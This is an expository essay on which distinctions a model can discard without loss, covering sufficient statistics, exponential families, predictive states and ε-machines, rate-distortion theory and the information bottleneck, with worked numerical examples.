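# Which distinctions a useful model should discard: lossy compression, coarse-graining and predictive sufficiency

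## What it means for a model to discard a distinction

A model is a simplified description of some part of the world. People use models to predict what will happen, to choose what to do, or to work out what effects a change would have. Every usable model leaves things out, and so treats some different situations as the same. Researchers in several fields, including statistics, information theory, physics, decision theory and the study of causation, have worked out exact conditions under which a model can do this without harm, but these conditions do not always agree.

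A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Even if each molecule were a point, a complete description in classical mechanics would need three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, or about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers in all. An engineer who wants the pressure on the walls needs only the number of molecules, the volume and the temperature. Temperature is proportional to the mean squared speed of the molecules. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives the relative fluctuation of that mean as about 1/√N for N particles. This is roughly six parts in a trillion for the litre of air, but a tenth for a gas of 100 particles, which makes temperature unreliable for so small a gas. The engineer's three numbers also don't help predict where a particular molecule will be a moment later.

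### Partitions and coarse-graining

A model makes a *distinction* between two situations when it represents them differently. A model of a gas that records only temperature, volume and number of molecules discards the distinction between any two arrangements of the molecules that agree on those three quantities. It therefore divides all possible situations into classes, with each situation in exactly one class, and treats the members of a class as the same. This division is called a *partition*. Physicists call the detailed states microstates and the classes macrostates, and a many-to-one map from microstates to macrostates is a *coarse-graining*.

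Any quantity computed from data partitions the possible data sets, putting two in the same class when the quantity has the same value for both. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), the statistician Ronald Fisher pictured each possible sample as a point in a space with one dimension per observation. These classes are then regions where the chosen statistics stay constant, which he called "isostatistical".

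One partition is coarser than another if merging whole classes of the other produces it. Sorting people by decade of birth, for example, is coarser than sorting them by year of birth. Many pairs of partitions can't be ordered this way. Merging birth-year classes doesn't produce height classes, and merging height classes doesn't produce birth-year classes. Choosing a model therefore involves choosing which distinctions to keep as well as how much detail, because two models with the same number of classes can group the same things differently.

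Compression is *lossless* if a reader can rebuild the original exactly from the compressed version, as with a zip file, and *lossy* if several originals lead to the same compressed version, as with most digital photographs. Coarse-graining is lossy by definition, and Rizi describes it that way. The loss matters for a model only if it removes information relevant to the question being asked, and checking this requires a way to measure information about one particular thing.

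### Entropy, mutual information and a limit on processing

Information theory starts from *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a quantity X, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, each with probability p(x). One flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten independent flips have 10 bits.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing Y removes, on average, from the uncertainty about X:

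I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The measure is symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by exactly as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It also defines lossless compression precisely. Armano (2025) notes in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* that a map F loses no information about X when H(X|F(X)) = 0.

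Now let Y be the thing one wants to know, X the data, and F(X) any summary computed from the data alone. The *data processing inequality* states:

I(Y;F(X)) ≤ I(Y;X)

No calculation on the data, with or without added randomness, can produce information about Y that the data did not already hold. A summary can therefore hold at most as much information about Y as the data does. The interesting case is a model that drops distinctions and still keeps all of that information.

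### Sufficient summaries

Fisher defined that case in 1922. He wrote that "the object of statistical methods is the reduction of data", and he wanted a criterion for a reduction that keeps all the relevant information. A statistic, any quantity computed from a sample, is *sufficient* for an unknown parameter if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the parameter once that statistic is known.

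In symbols, let t be the unknown parameter and p(x|t) the probability of the data x if t is the true value. A summary T(X) is sufficient for t when two functions g and h exist such that

p(x|t) = g(T(x), t) h(x)

The factor h may depend on every detail of the data, but it does not depend on t, so it cancels in the ratio p(x|t₁)/p(x|t₂), which compares two candidate values of t. The ratio therefore depends on the data only through T(x).

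In terms of mutual information, the same condition is I(t;T(X)) = I(t;X), which is the equality case of the data processing inequality. This version needs a prior distribution over t, because mutual information is defined between two random variables. For ordinary parameters, the two definitions match if the equality holds for every prior. Fisher, who thought priors arbitrary, could do without them because the factorisation doesn't use one.

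He also gave an example of how an insufficient summary loses information. One can estimate the spread of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution by averaging either the absolute or the squared deviations from the mean. Both methods give the right answer with unlimited data, but only the average squared deviation holds all the relevant information. An observer who keeps only the average absolute deviation needs about 14 per cent more observations to reach the same accuracy.

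Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement because the complete data set always meets it. A *minimal sufficient* statistic is a sufficient statistic that one can compute from every other sufficient statistic. Its partition is the coarsest that loses no information about t, and every other sufficient partition subdivides its classes.

The textbook test for a minimal sufficient statistic puts two samples x and y in the same class exactly when the ratio p(y|t)/p(x|t) is the same for every parameter value t. Cavalcante and Patriota (2026), in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, show that this test can fail for continuous data. A density can be altered on a set of probability zero without changing any probabilities, so they take the normal density and set it to zero at one point for each parameter value, choosing the points so that every possible sample has density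 zero for some parameter value. Under the test, no two samples can then share a class, even though the sum of the observations is still sufficient. They fix this by starting from a summary already known to be sufficient and comparing the densities at only a countable set of parameter values. The problem cannot arise when every possible sample has positive probability, as with coin flips.

### Ten flips of a coin

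Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability t, somewhere strictly between 0 and 1, and the flips are independent. Ten flips can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A particular sequence with k heads has probability

p(x|t) = tᵏ (1 − t)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

whatever the order of the heads. This already has the form of the factorisation, with T(x) = k and h(x) = 1, so the number of heads is sufficient for the bias. Given that four of the ten flips were heads, for instance, each of the 210 possible arrangements has probability 1/210, for a fair coin and a heavily loaded one alike. The arrangement holds no evidence about t.

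The number of heads is also minimal. For two sequences with k and k′ heads, the ratio of their probabilities is (t/(1 − t)) raised to the power k − k′, which is constant in t only if k = k′. So the coarsest sufficient partition has 11 classes, one for each count from 0 to 10.

If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the amounts of information are easy to work out:

| What the model keeps | Classes | Entropy of the summary (bits) | Information about the bias (bits) |
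|---|---|---|---|
| The full sequence | 1,024 | 8.45 | 1.23 |
| Heads in the first five flips and in the last five | 36 | 4.68 | 1.23 |
| The number of heads | 11 | 3.46 | 1.23 |
| The first flip only | 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The full sequence has less than 10 bits of entropy because, when a coin's bias is unknown, each flip gives some information about the others. Reducing the sequence to the count discards almost 5 bits, which is most of the information in the ten flips, but loses no information about the bias.

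Now change the question. Someone suspects that the flips are not independent, and that the coin, or the person flipping it, tends to repeat the last result. A simple model for this makes the first flip fair and lets each later flip repeat the one before with unknown probability r. Independence is the case r = 1/2. A sequence with s repeats among its nine successive pairs then has probability

p(x|r) = ½ rˢ (1 − r)⁹⁻ˢ

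The sequences HHHHHTTTTT and HTHTHTHTHT both have five heads, so the 11-class model puts them in the same class. But the first has eight repeats and the second has none. If r is 1/2, they are equally probable, and if r is 0.9, the first is 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as probable as the second. Keeping only the count of heads therefore discards nearly all the evidence about r.

For this question the minimal sufficient statistic is the number of repeats, which makes 10 classes. The new partition separates the two sequences above, but it does not refine the old one, because it merges HHHHHTTTTT with HHHHHHHHHT, which also has eight repeats but points to a very different bias. A model that must answer both questions has to keep both numbers, which can occur in 51 combinations. That is still a small fraction of 1,024, but several times the number of classes required for either question alone.

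Fisher remarked that what counts as relevant in the data depends on what the investigator wants to know, which is sometimes only the standard deviation of a population or only a correlation.

### Why exact sufficiency is rare

The coin has another convenient property. A thousand flips, or a million, still boil down to one number besides the number of flips. Georges Darmois in 1935, and E. J. G. Pitman and Bernard Koopman in 1936, found how special this is; Koopman's version appeared in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*. The Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem concerns independent draws from one distribution with an unknown parameter. Under certain conditions, a sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as the sample grows exists only if the distributions form an *exponential family*, that is, only if one can write them as

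p(x|t) = h(x) exp(w₁(t)f₁(x) + … + wₘ(t)fₘ(x) − A(t))

These families have such summaries because multiplying the probabilities of independent observations adds up the exponents, so the data bear on t only through m sums, one for each function f. For the coin, the single sum is the number of heads. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the two sums are those of the observations and of their squares. The hard part of the theorem is showing that, under its conditions, no other families have such summaries.

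The theorem fails without its conditions. One is that the range of possible values must not depend on t. The uniform distribution between 0 and t violates this condition, and its family is not exponential even though the largest observation is sufficient for any number of observations. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) uses this example to correct a statement of the theorem that omitted the condition. Another condition is some kind of smoothness. Without it, one could interleave the decimal digits of a thousand measurements into one long decimal and count the result as a one-number summary. Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, rules this out by requiring the summary to be locally Lipschitz, which means roughly that a small change in the data cannot cause a disproportionate change in the summary. Hipp proved that under this requirement,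 if the distributions also spread over the whole real line, only an exponential family allows a sufficient reduction to one real number.

Outside these families, a sufficient statistic may be able to discard very little. Fisher's example was the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, with an unknown centre. The mean of 100 observations from it is no more accurate than a single observation, and the minimal sufficient statistic keeps all 100 values, discarding only their order. Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, found much the same for discrete data in which each value has positive probability. If the family is not exponential, there is an infinite set of samples on which every sufficient statistic can discard only the order of the observations.

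In a gas at equilibrium, the probability of a microstate falls off exponentially with its energy, so for a fixed volume and number of molecules the total energy is sufficient for the temperature. This is not a coincidence, since exponential families are also the distributions with the greatest entropy for given averages, a connection that *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) sets out. Most of what people want to model has no such simple sufficient statistic. Cook (2020), in *Sufficient statistic paradox*, recalls that the statistician Persi Diaconis saw a paradox here, because useful sufficient statistics seem to need exponential families, while modern statistics works with far richer families. Anyone who wants a small model of such data will usually have to decide which information about the target to give up.

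### Sufficient for what?

The coin example shows that a summary is sufficient only for a particular target, and the six views in the following sections differ on what that target should be. The first, from the study of random processes, takes the whole future as its target and merges two histories only if they give the same probabilities for everything that comes next. The information bottleneck, a method from information theory, lets the user choose a relevance variable and trade accuracy about it against the size of the summary. Physicists more often use the dynamics to decide what to keep, and they keep the large-scale quantities whose future they can predict from those quantities alone.

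In decision theory, a distinction matters if it changes what an agent should do. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016) explains that a sufficient statistic is good enough for every possible loss function. An agent may have only one, so the decision-theoretic standard can permit a coarser model than Fisher's criterion. In causal inference, a distinction matters if it changes the effect of setting a variable from outside. Natural latents are variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer could read off from each part alone. The argument for keeping them is that other models of the same system would have to contain them too.

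## First view: keep exactly what predicts the future

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the theory of computational mechanics in 1989. Its central object is the coarsest sufficient summary of a process's past, where "sufficient" means that the summary keeps all the information the past contains about the process's entire future, rather than about a single quantity such as a coin's bias.

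Take a process that produces one symbol after another, such as a string of 0s and 1s, and call everything it has produced so far its history. Two histories u and v are equivalent when

P(future | u) = P(future | v)

for every possible future of any length. The classes of equivalent histories are the *predictive states* of the process. Crutchfield and Young called them causal states, but the definition only compares histories that occur on their own and involves no intervention. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* remarks that physicists use the word "causal" more casually than statisticians do.

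A coin with a known bias has one predictive state, because no history changes the odds of what follows. If the bias is unknown, the states after ten flips are the 11 classes from the earlier coin example, because each number of heads gives different odds for later flips. A process that repeats a pattern of p different symbols has p states, one for each position in the pattern.

For harder processes, *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) describes a way to build the partition in steps. The first step groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Later steps split these groups wherever the probabilities for the next two symbols differ, then the next three, and so on. The predictive states are the limit of this procedure.

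### Why no other partition does as well

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the predictive states are sufficient, minimal and unique. Sufficiency follows almost directly from the definition, because all histories in a state give the same probabilities for the future. An observer who knows only the state therefore makes the same forecasts as one who knows the whole history. In terms of mutual information, I(state; future) = I(past; future).

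To prove that the predictive states are minimal, suppose another partition puts histories from two different predictive states into one class. The forecast for that class is a mixture of two different probability distributions, and the entropy of such a mixture is always greater than the average entropy of its parts. The partition therefore leaves more uncertainty about the future than necessary. So any partition that predicts as well as the predictive states must keep them separate, and can differ from them only by subdividing them. Each of its classes then determines the predictive state, so the partition has at least as much entropy. If it has exactly as much, it doesn't subdivide them, and its classes are the predictive states themselves, except possibly for histories that together have probability zero.

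A model that forgets most of the past might seem to run a risk, since a detail that is irrelevant today could become relevant after tomorrow's observation. Predictive states rule this out. Let u and v be equivalent histories, a the next symbol and F any event after that. Since "a, then F" is itself a possible future, u and v give it the same probability:

P(a | u) P(F | ua) = P(a | v) P(F | va)

The histories u and v also give the same probability to a, so those factors cancel, which leaves P(F | ua) = P(F | va). The longer histories ua and va are therefore equivalent too, so an observer can work out the new state from the old state and the new symbol without looking at the history again. The predictive states, together with the probabilities of each symbol and the state change it causes, make up the *ε-machine* of the process.

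These proofs assume that time moves in steps, the symbols come from a countable set, and the statistics of the process do not change over time. The probabilist Frank Knight had already proved a version without these restrictions in 1975. According to *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes*, researchers have independently invented variations on the scheme at least six times. The oldest known version, by the philosopher Wesley Salmon in the 1960s, concerned scientific explanation, and others come from machine learning. The physicist Peter Grassberger disputes that Crutchfield and Young were first, citing his own 1986 paper.

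### How much a predictor has to store

Three quantities describe a process in this theory:

- The *statistical complexity*, C, is the entropy of the predictive state. It measures how many bits about the past the best predictor stores, on average.
- The *excess entropy*, E, is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future.
- The *entropy rate*, h, is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains for someone who knows the predictive state.

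Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, illustrate these with two small examples. The *golden mean process* produces 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After a 0, it is always 1. Only the last symbol affects the future, so there are two predictive states, "last symbol 1" and "last symbol 0". The process moves from the first to the second half of the time and always returns one step later. It therefore spends 2/3 of its time in the first and 1/3 in the second, which gives

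C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits

h = (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 2/3 bit

(Barnett and Crutchfield print 0.918 for the entropy rate as well, but their formula gives 2/3.) The excess entropy is about 0.252 bits. A perfect predictor of this process has to store more than three times as much information as the past and the future share.

The difference arises because two states can lead to the same future. Suppose someone sees only the future and tries to infer the starting state. If the first symbol is 0, the state must have been "last symbol 1". If the first symbol is 1, which happens 2/3 of the time, the two states are equally likely. Later symbols can't help, because the process is in the same state after that 1 either way. So the future leaves an average of 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the state, and provides 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.252 bits of information about it.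 The predictor still needs to know the state exactly, because the probability of a 1 is 1/2 in one state and 1 in the other.

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that E is never greater than C, and that the two are equal only if the whole future would reveal the present state. When each possible block of the last R symbols is its own predictive state, C = E + Rh. The golden mean process has R = 1.

In the *even process*, 1s come only in blocks of even length, separated by 0s. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is odd, the next symbol must be 1. There are again two predictive states, "even" and "odd", with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so C and h are the same as before. But E now equals C, because an observer of the future can count the 1s before the next 0 and learn whether the process started in the even or the odd state.

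| Process | Predictive states | Stored, C (bits) | Shared, E (bits) | Entropy rate, h (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternating 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Golden mean | 2 | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| Even | 2 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.667 |

The even process also shows why predictive states are more useful than a record of recent symbols. No fixed window is always long enough, since a window containing only 1s does not show where the block began. The last ten symbols are all 1s about 3 per cent of the time, and the odds are then still two to one in favour of "even", the same as before any symbols were seen. A longer window fails less often, but a predictor with two states and the right updating rule never fails.

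Which distinctions are worth keeping depends on the process. For the even process, the only thing worth recording is whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. A model of the golden mean process that recorded this in addition to what it needs would store 1.53 bits and predict no better.

### When the observer also acts

So far the observer has only watched, but an agent's actions also affect what it sees, and its model has to cover the consequences of actions it may never take. Barnett and Crutchfield extend the theory to this case. A history now contains a system's inputs and outputs, which for an agent are its actions and their outcomes. Two histories are equivalent when they give the same probabilities for future outcomes under every possible sequence of future actions. The resulting states predict how the system will respond, but not what the agent will do. With their transition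 probabilities, they form an *ε-transducer*.

One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples is a device that receives a 0 or a 1 at each step and returns a 0 or a 1. If the count of 1s it has received since the last 0 is even, it returns its input unchanged. If the count is odd, it returns the opposite. The device therefore has two states, even and odd. As with the even process, no fixed window of inputs is always enough to identify the state. The last input and output together are enough. If the last input was 0, the count is now even. If the device returned a 0 for a 1, the count was odd and is now even. If it returned a 1 for a 1, the count was even and is now odd.

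Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) proved in *AI in a vat* that every predictive world model can be reduced to the ε-transducer. They define a world model as a sequence of states in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the current outcome, and later actions cannot affect earlier states. A world model is *predictive* if its state holds no information about future outcomes beyond what past actions and outcomes contain. Every model that an agent could compute in real time is predictive, since the agent has only its own past to work with.

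States of a predictive world model can be merged if, for every action, they give the same probabilities for each outcome and for moving to each merged class. Such a merger is a *bisimulation*. Rosas and colleagues show that merging as far as possible produces the ε-transducer, whatever the starting model. Two agents could therefore keep very different records of the same environment, but if both records were fully predictive, removing the redundant distinctions would leave the same states.

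The result does not extend to models whose states contain information that the agent lacks, such as the true position of an object it can't see. For these models, merging equivalent states may not produce the smallest possible model. A state can be redundant even though no other state matches it, because its outcome probabilities are a weighted combination of several other states' probabilities. Rosas and colleagues point out that a linear transformation can always remove this redundancy if we allow negative "probabilities". The smaller model still gives correct probabilities for outcomes, but we can't simulate it by drawing one state after another.

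### The price of exactness

Even a simple machine can have infinitely many predictive states. One example has two hidden states, A and B. In A it always prints 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B it either prints 1 and stays there, or prints 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. An observer who sees only the symbols knows that the machine is in A right after a 0. After n further 1s, the probability that it is in B is n/(n + 1), so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is n/(2n + 2). This probability takes the values 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, and never repeats. Each value of n therefore needs its own predictive state, so the smallest predictor of this two-state machine has infinitely many states.

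In this case prediction is easier than the number of states suggests, because long runs of 1s are rare. The statistical complexity is only about 2.71 bits. A model that treated all runs of ten or more 1s as the same would have 11 states. It would lump different states together only about 0.6 per cent of the time, and its forecast for the next symbol would then be wrong by less than five percentage points. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that other processes can have a continuum of predictive states, in which case no finite memory may be enough for exact prediction.

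Another objection is that the definition gives all futures equal weight. A weather forecaster may care about next week but not the next century, yet the definition puts two histories in different predictive states even if they give the same probabilities for the next L symbols and differ only afterwards. Shalizi and Crutchfield concede that a model that merged these states would predict those L symbols just as well with less memory. They call their states optimal for "the hardest job", predicting futures of all lengths.

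A partition designed for a short horizon can lose the updating property. Take the sequence 001001001… An observer who wants to predict only the next symbol needs just two classes, since the next symbol is 0 both after a 1 and after the first 0 of a pair. But when that 0 arrives, the observer can't tell whether it is the first or the second, and so doesn't know which class comes next. The three predictive states avoid this problem because predicting the whole future requires separating the position after a 1 from the position after the first 0.

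Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, studies how the distinctions needed to predict a fixed number of steps ahead change over time. The example is an infinite row of bits with only the first visible. At each step, a rule picks one of the hidden bits and copies it to the visible position. If the rule is about to pick bits 2, 5 and 2, an observer who wants to predict the next three readings needs to know only the current reading and hidden bits 2 and 5. Later forecasts will need other bits. When the rule carries out a universal computation, meaning one that can imitate any computer program, no algorithm can decide for every bit whether the rule will ever pick it. In a finite system, a long enough search always gives the answer.

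This is a problem both for anyone with a short horizon who hopes to list in advance every distinction that later forecasts will need, and for the whole-future standard. The exact partition for predicting every later reading keeps the hidden bits that the rule eventually selects and discards the rest. So in some systems this partition exists, but no algorithm can work out everything it discards.

The definition also requires exactly equal probabilities, so even a tiny difference separates two states. Suppose a 1 follows a 1 with probability 0.50 and follows a 0 with probability 0.51. The last symbol then determines the predictive state, and an exact predictor stores 0.9999 bits, even though the past and the future share only about 0.00007 bits of information. If the 0.51 were 0.50, the process would be a fair coin and the predictor would not need to store anything.

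With a difference this small, it would take about 40,000 symbols for the gap between the two frequencies to reach even twice its standard error. Methods that reconstruct predictive states from data therefore can't require exact equality. The CSSR algorithm, which *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* recommends, uses statistical tests, and with 1,000 symbols from this process such a test would usually fail to separate the two states. But this makes the partition depend on the amount of data rather than on how much a difference matters. Shalizi and Crutchfield expected a series of optimal models to lie between the ε-machine and a one-state model that stores nothing, each the smallest for its level of accuracy. The information bottleneck gives a way to choose among such models.

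## Second view: trade accuracy against size

The ε-machine is the smallest model that predicts as well as the whole past allows. If a few errors are acceptable, a much smaller model may be enough, and we can use information theory to calculate how much smaller.

### Fewest bits for a given error

According to IEEE's *Rate-distortion*, Claude Shannon formalised this trade-off in 1959, and his theory underlies compression formats such as JPEG and MP3. It starts from a *distortion function* d(x,z), which gives the cost of representing x by z. The *rate-distortion function* R(D) is the smallest number of bits per symbol that keeps the average distortion at or below D. For independent symbols it equals

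R(D) = min I(X;Z)

where the minimum runs over all ways of assigning x to z, random ones included, whose average distortion is at most D.

Take a long record of fair coin flips, and let each wrongly reproduced flip cost 1, so that D is the fraction of errors. Then for D up to 1/2,

R(D) = 1 − H(D)

where H(D) is the entropy of an event with probability D. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, prove this in two steps. A reader with the imperfect copy could rebuild the original from a list of which flips are wrong, and that list holds at most H(D) bits per flip. The original holds one bit per flip, so the copy must supply at least 1 − H(D). They then show that codes for long sequences can get as close to this limit as one likes.

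If 11 per cent of the coin flips may be wrong, half a bit per flip is enough. Storing every other flip and guessing the rest also uses half a bit per flip, but gets 25 per cent wrong. Better codes encode long sequences as units, even though the flips are independent.

All of this depends on the distortion function, and the convenient choices are often bad. Cover and Thomas point out that shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, even though a listener would hear almost no difference.

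### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, argued that choosing a distortion function arbitrarily amounts to choosing arbitrarily which features of the data matter. They proposed naming a second variable and keeping information about it instead. For a speech recording, this relevance variable could be the transcript for recognising words, or the speaker's identity for recognising people.

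Let X be the data, Y the relevance variable and Z a summary computed from X alone, possibly with some added randomness. The *information bottleneck* chooses the summary that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The term I(X;Z) is the number of bits the summary stores about the data, and I(Z;Y) is the number of bits it provides about the relevance variable Y. The constant β sets how many bits of storage one bit about Y is worth. Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, notes that Witsenhausen and Wyner had already studied this optimisation problem in 1975.

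Tishby and colleagues proved that the best summary satisfies

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−β d(x,z)) / N(x)

d(x,z) = Σ p(y|x) ln [p(y|x) / p(y|z)]

Here N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the sum runs over the values of Y. The quantity d(x,z) is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the forecast for Y from the input x and the forecast from the class z. It is zero when the two forecasts agree and grows as they differ more. Inputs therefore tend to share a class when they lead to similar forecasts, however different they are in other ways.

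The forecast for a class, p(y|z), is an average of the forecasts for the inputs in it, so the solution appears on both sides of the equation. Tishby and colleagues solve it iteratively. They start with any assignment, compute each class's size and forecast, reassign the inputs, and repeat. The procedure always converges, but it can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the original problem did not mention, appears because its average over inputs and classes is exactly I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), the information about Y that the summary loses. The bottleneck is therefore a rate-distortion problem that counts errors in predicting Y rather than errors in reproducing X. *The Information Bottleneck Revisited or How to Choose a Good Distortion Measure* (Harremoës and Tishby, 2007) sets out this equivalence.

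Plotting I(Z;Y) against I(X;Z) for the best summaries gives the trade-off curve, whose slope at each point is 1/β. If β is 10, storing another bit is worthwhile only if it adds at least a tenth of a bit about Y. At β = 0, all inputs go into one class. As β grows without limit, only inputs with identical forecasts share a class, and Domb gives a short proof that this partition is the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y.

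### Four inputs

Suppose X takes four equally likely values, for which Y = 1 has probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. These probabilities all differ, so the minimal sufficient statistic keeps all four values apart and stores 2 bits. It provides 0.405 bits of information about Y.

| Summary | Stored, I(X;Z) (bits) | About Y, I(Z;Y) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All four inputs separate | 2 | 0.405 |
| 0.9 with 0.8, and 0.2 with 0.1 | 1 | 0.390 |
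| 0.9 with 0.2, and 0.8 with 0.1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 with 0.1, and 0.8 with 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Best summary for β = 3 | 0.75 | 0.325 |

Merging neighbours halves the storage and loses less than 4 per cent of the information about Y. Merging the classes with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.8 gives a forecast of 0.85, and the divergences from the original forecasts are 0.016 and 0.013 bits respectively. Their average, 0.014 bits, matches the loss of information between the first two rows. The other two pairings give the same number of classes but keep almost none of the information about Y.

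For β below 2, the best summary of these inputs stores nothing. Between 2 and about 50, it uses two classes, roughly the neighbouring pairs, but assigns inputs to them partly at random. At β = 3, for example, the 0.8 input goes into the same class as most of the 0.9s only 94 per cent of the time. This randomness reduces the number of bits stored about X, and at this β the reduction outweighs the lost accuracy. Above about 50, the summary begins to separate the members of each pair.

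Strouse and Schwab (2016) propose a variant that penalizes the entropy of the summary, H(Z), instead of I(X;Z). Randomizing the assignment then no longer reduces the penalty, so every input goes into one class. With these four inputs, any β between about 2.6 and 70 gives exactly the two neighbouring pairs. This version is more natural for someone who wants a partition.

### Sufficiency away from the lossless end

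Exact sufficiency is useful even when some loss is acceptable. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, proved that replacing X by any statistic S that is sufficient for Y leaves the whole trade-off curve unchanged. The proof takes an arbitrary summary Z and averages its assignment rule over all inputs that share a value of S. Those inputs lead to the same forecast for Y, so the averaged summary is as informative about Y as Z. It also stores I(X;Z|S) fewer bits about X, which are the bits Z used to distinguish inputs with the same S. Armstrong credits Harremoës and Tishby with a brief version of the argument for finite sets of inputs.

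A forecaster predicting the next flip of a coin of unknown bias from the last ten flips can therefore start with the 11 possible counts of heads instead of the 1,024 possible sequences. At any given size, the best summary of the counts predicts at least as well as any summary of the full sequences.

Armstrong's equalities require exact sufficiency, which is rare. *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (Hirche and Winter, 2020) covers the approximate case. If every input's forecast is close to the forecast of the class it joins, merging lowers the curve by at most a fixed amount. The number of classes needed for a given closeness depends on how many values Y has, not on how many X has. For example, a set of photographs with ten possible labels needs no more classes when the photographs get larger.

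Their guarantee is weak in small problems, though. For the four inputs above, it limits the loss from merging neighbours to 0.58 bits, which is more than the total information the inputs provide about Y. The actual loss is 0.014 bits.

### Compressing the past to predict the future

Choosing a relevance variable is easier for a sequence of observations, because the future is an obvious candidate. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, by Shalizi and Crutchfield, had already related the bottleneck to predictive states. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, then applied it to time series, with the past as X and the future as Y. They maximise

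I(Z;future) − λ I(past;Z)

which is the same problem with λ = 1/β, so that λ is the price of storage.

They proved that as λ approaches zero, the best summary becomes the partition into predictive states. λ has to stay positive because at λ = 0 size doesn't affect the score. A model that remembers the entire past predicts as well as the predictive states, so it would then score the same. At any positive λ it scores lower, by λ times the extra entropy it stores.

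Still and colleagues computed the curve for several processes, using histories of three symbols and futures of two. For the golden mean process, which never produces two 0s in a row, the method found the two predictive states. Recording which state the process is in takes 0.92 of the 2.25 bits in a three-symbol history, and the other 59 per cent is useless for prediction.

The benefit of accepting some error varies greatly between processes. For the repeating sequence 00110011…, a four-state model stores 2 bits and predicts every symbol. The best two-state model predicts whether the next two symbols will be equal but not what they are, so it stores 1 bit and predicts 1 bit. Everywhere along this curve, storing less information reduces the information predicted by the same amount.

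Another of their processes produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An exact predictor has to distinguish all eight three-symbol histories and store 2.98 bits, which provide only 0.23 bits of information about the next two symbols. A model with four states is a third of the size and keeps half of that information. Keeping 90 per cent of it requires a model 70 per cent of the full size.

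This method also gives a sensible answer for the earlier process that is almost a fair coin. An exact predictor of that process stores nearly a full bit for almost no gain, whereas the best bottleneck model stores nothing unless β is above about 10,000.

In a short sample of real data, chance patterns make the past look more informative than it is. Still and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess, which grows with the number of states. In samples of 100 symbols, the corrected score was highest at two states for the golden mean process and three for the even process, in which 1s come in blocks of even length. The even process has two predictive states, but the bottleneck here sorts histories of three symbols, and the history 111 doesn't show which state the process is in, so it gets a third state.

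### When the data determine the answer

In many classification problems each input has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) showed that the bottleneck works poorly in this case.

A summary can never provide more bits about Y than it stores about X, and it can never provide more than H(Y). When Y is a function of X, the best summaries reach both limits:

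I(Z;Y) = min{I(X;Z), H(Y)}

The curve is a straight line of slope 1 until Z is simply the label, and is flat from there on. On the slope, each stored bit gives exactly one bit about Y. When β is above 1, that gain outweighs the penalty for storing the bit, so the best summary is the full label. When β is below 1, the penalty is larger and the best summary is empty. At β = 1, all points on the slope tie. Varying β therefore never singles out a compromise between the full label and an empty summary, although β was introduced for that purpose.

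This follows from Armstrong's theorem. If Y is a function of X, then Y is a sufficient statistic, and the problem reduces to compressing the label Y while keeping information about Y.

Kolchinsky and colleagues fix the search by penalizing the square of the storage, β I(X;Z)², with β now multiplying the storage term. Each further bit then adds a larger penalty than the one before, so different values of β lead to solutions that store different amounts. They tried both versions on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With the ordinary objective, they found only three kinds of good solution: no compression, one cluster for each of the ten digits, and a single cluster for everything. With the squared version, they found solutions with 10, 6, 3 and 1 clusters as β rose.

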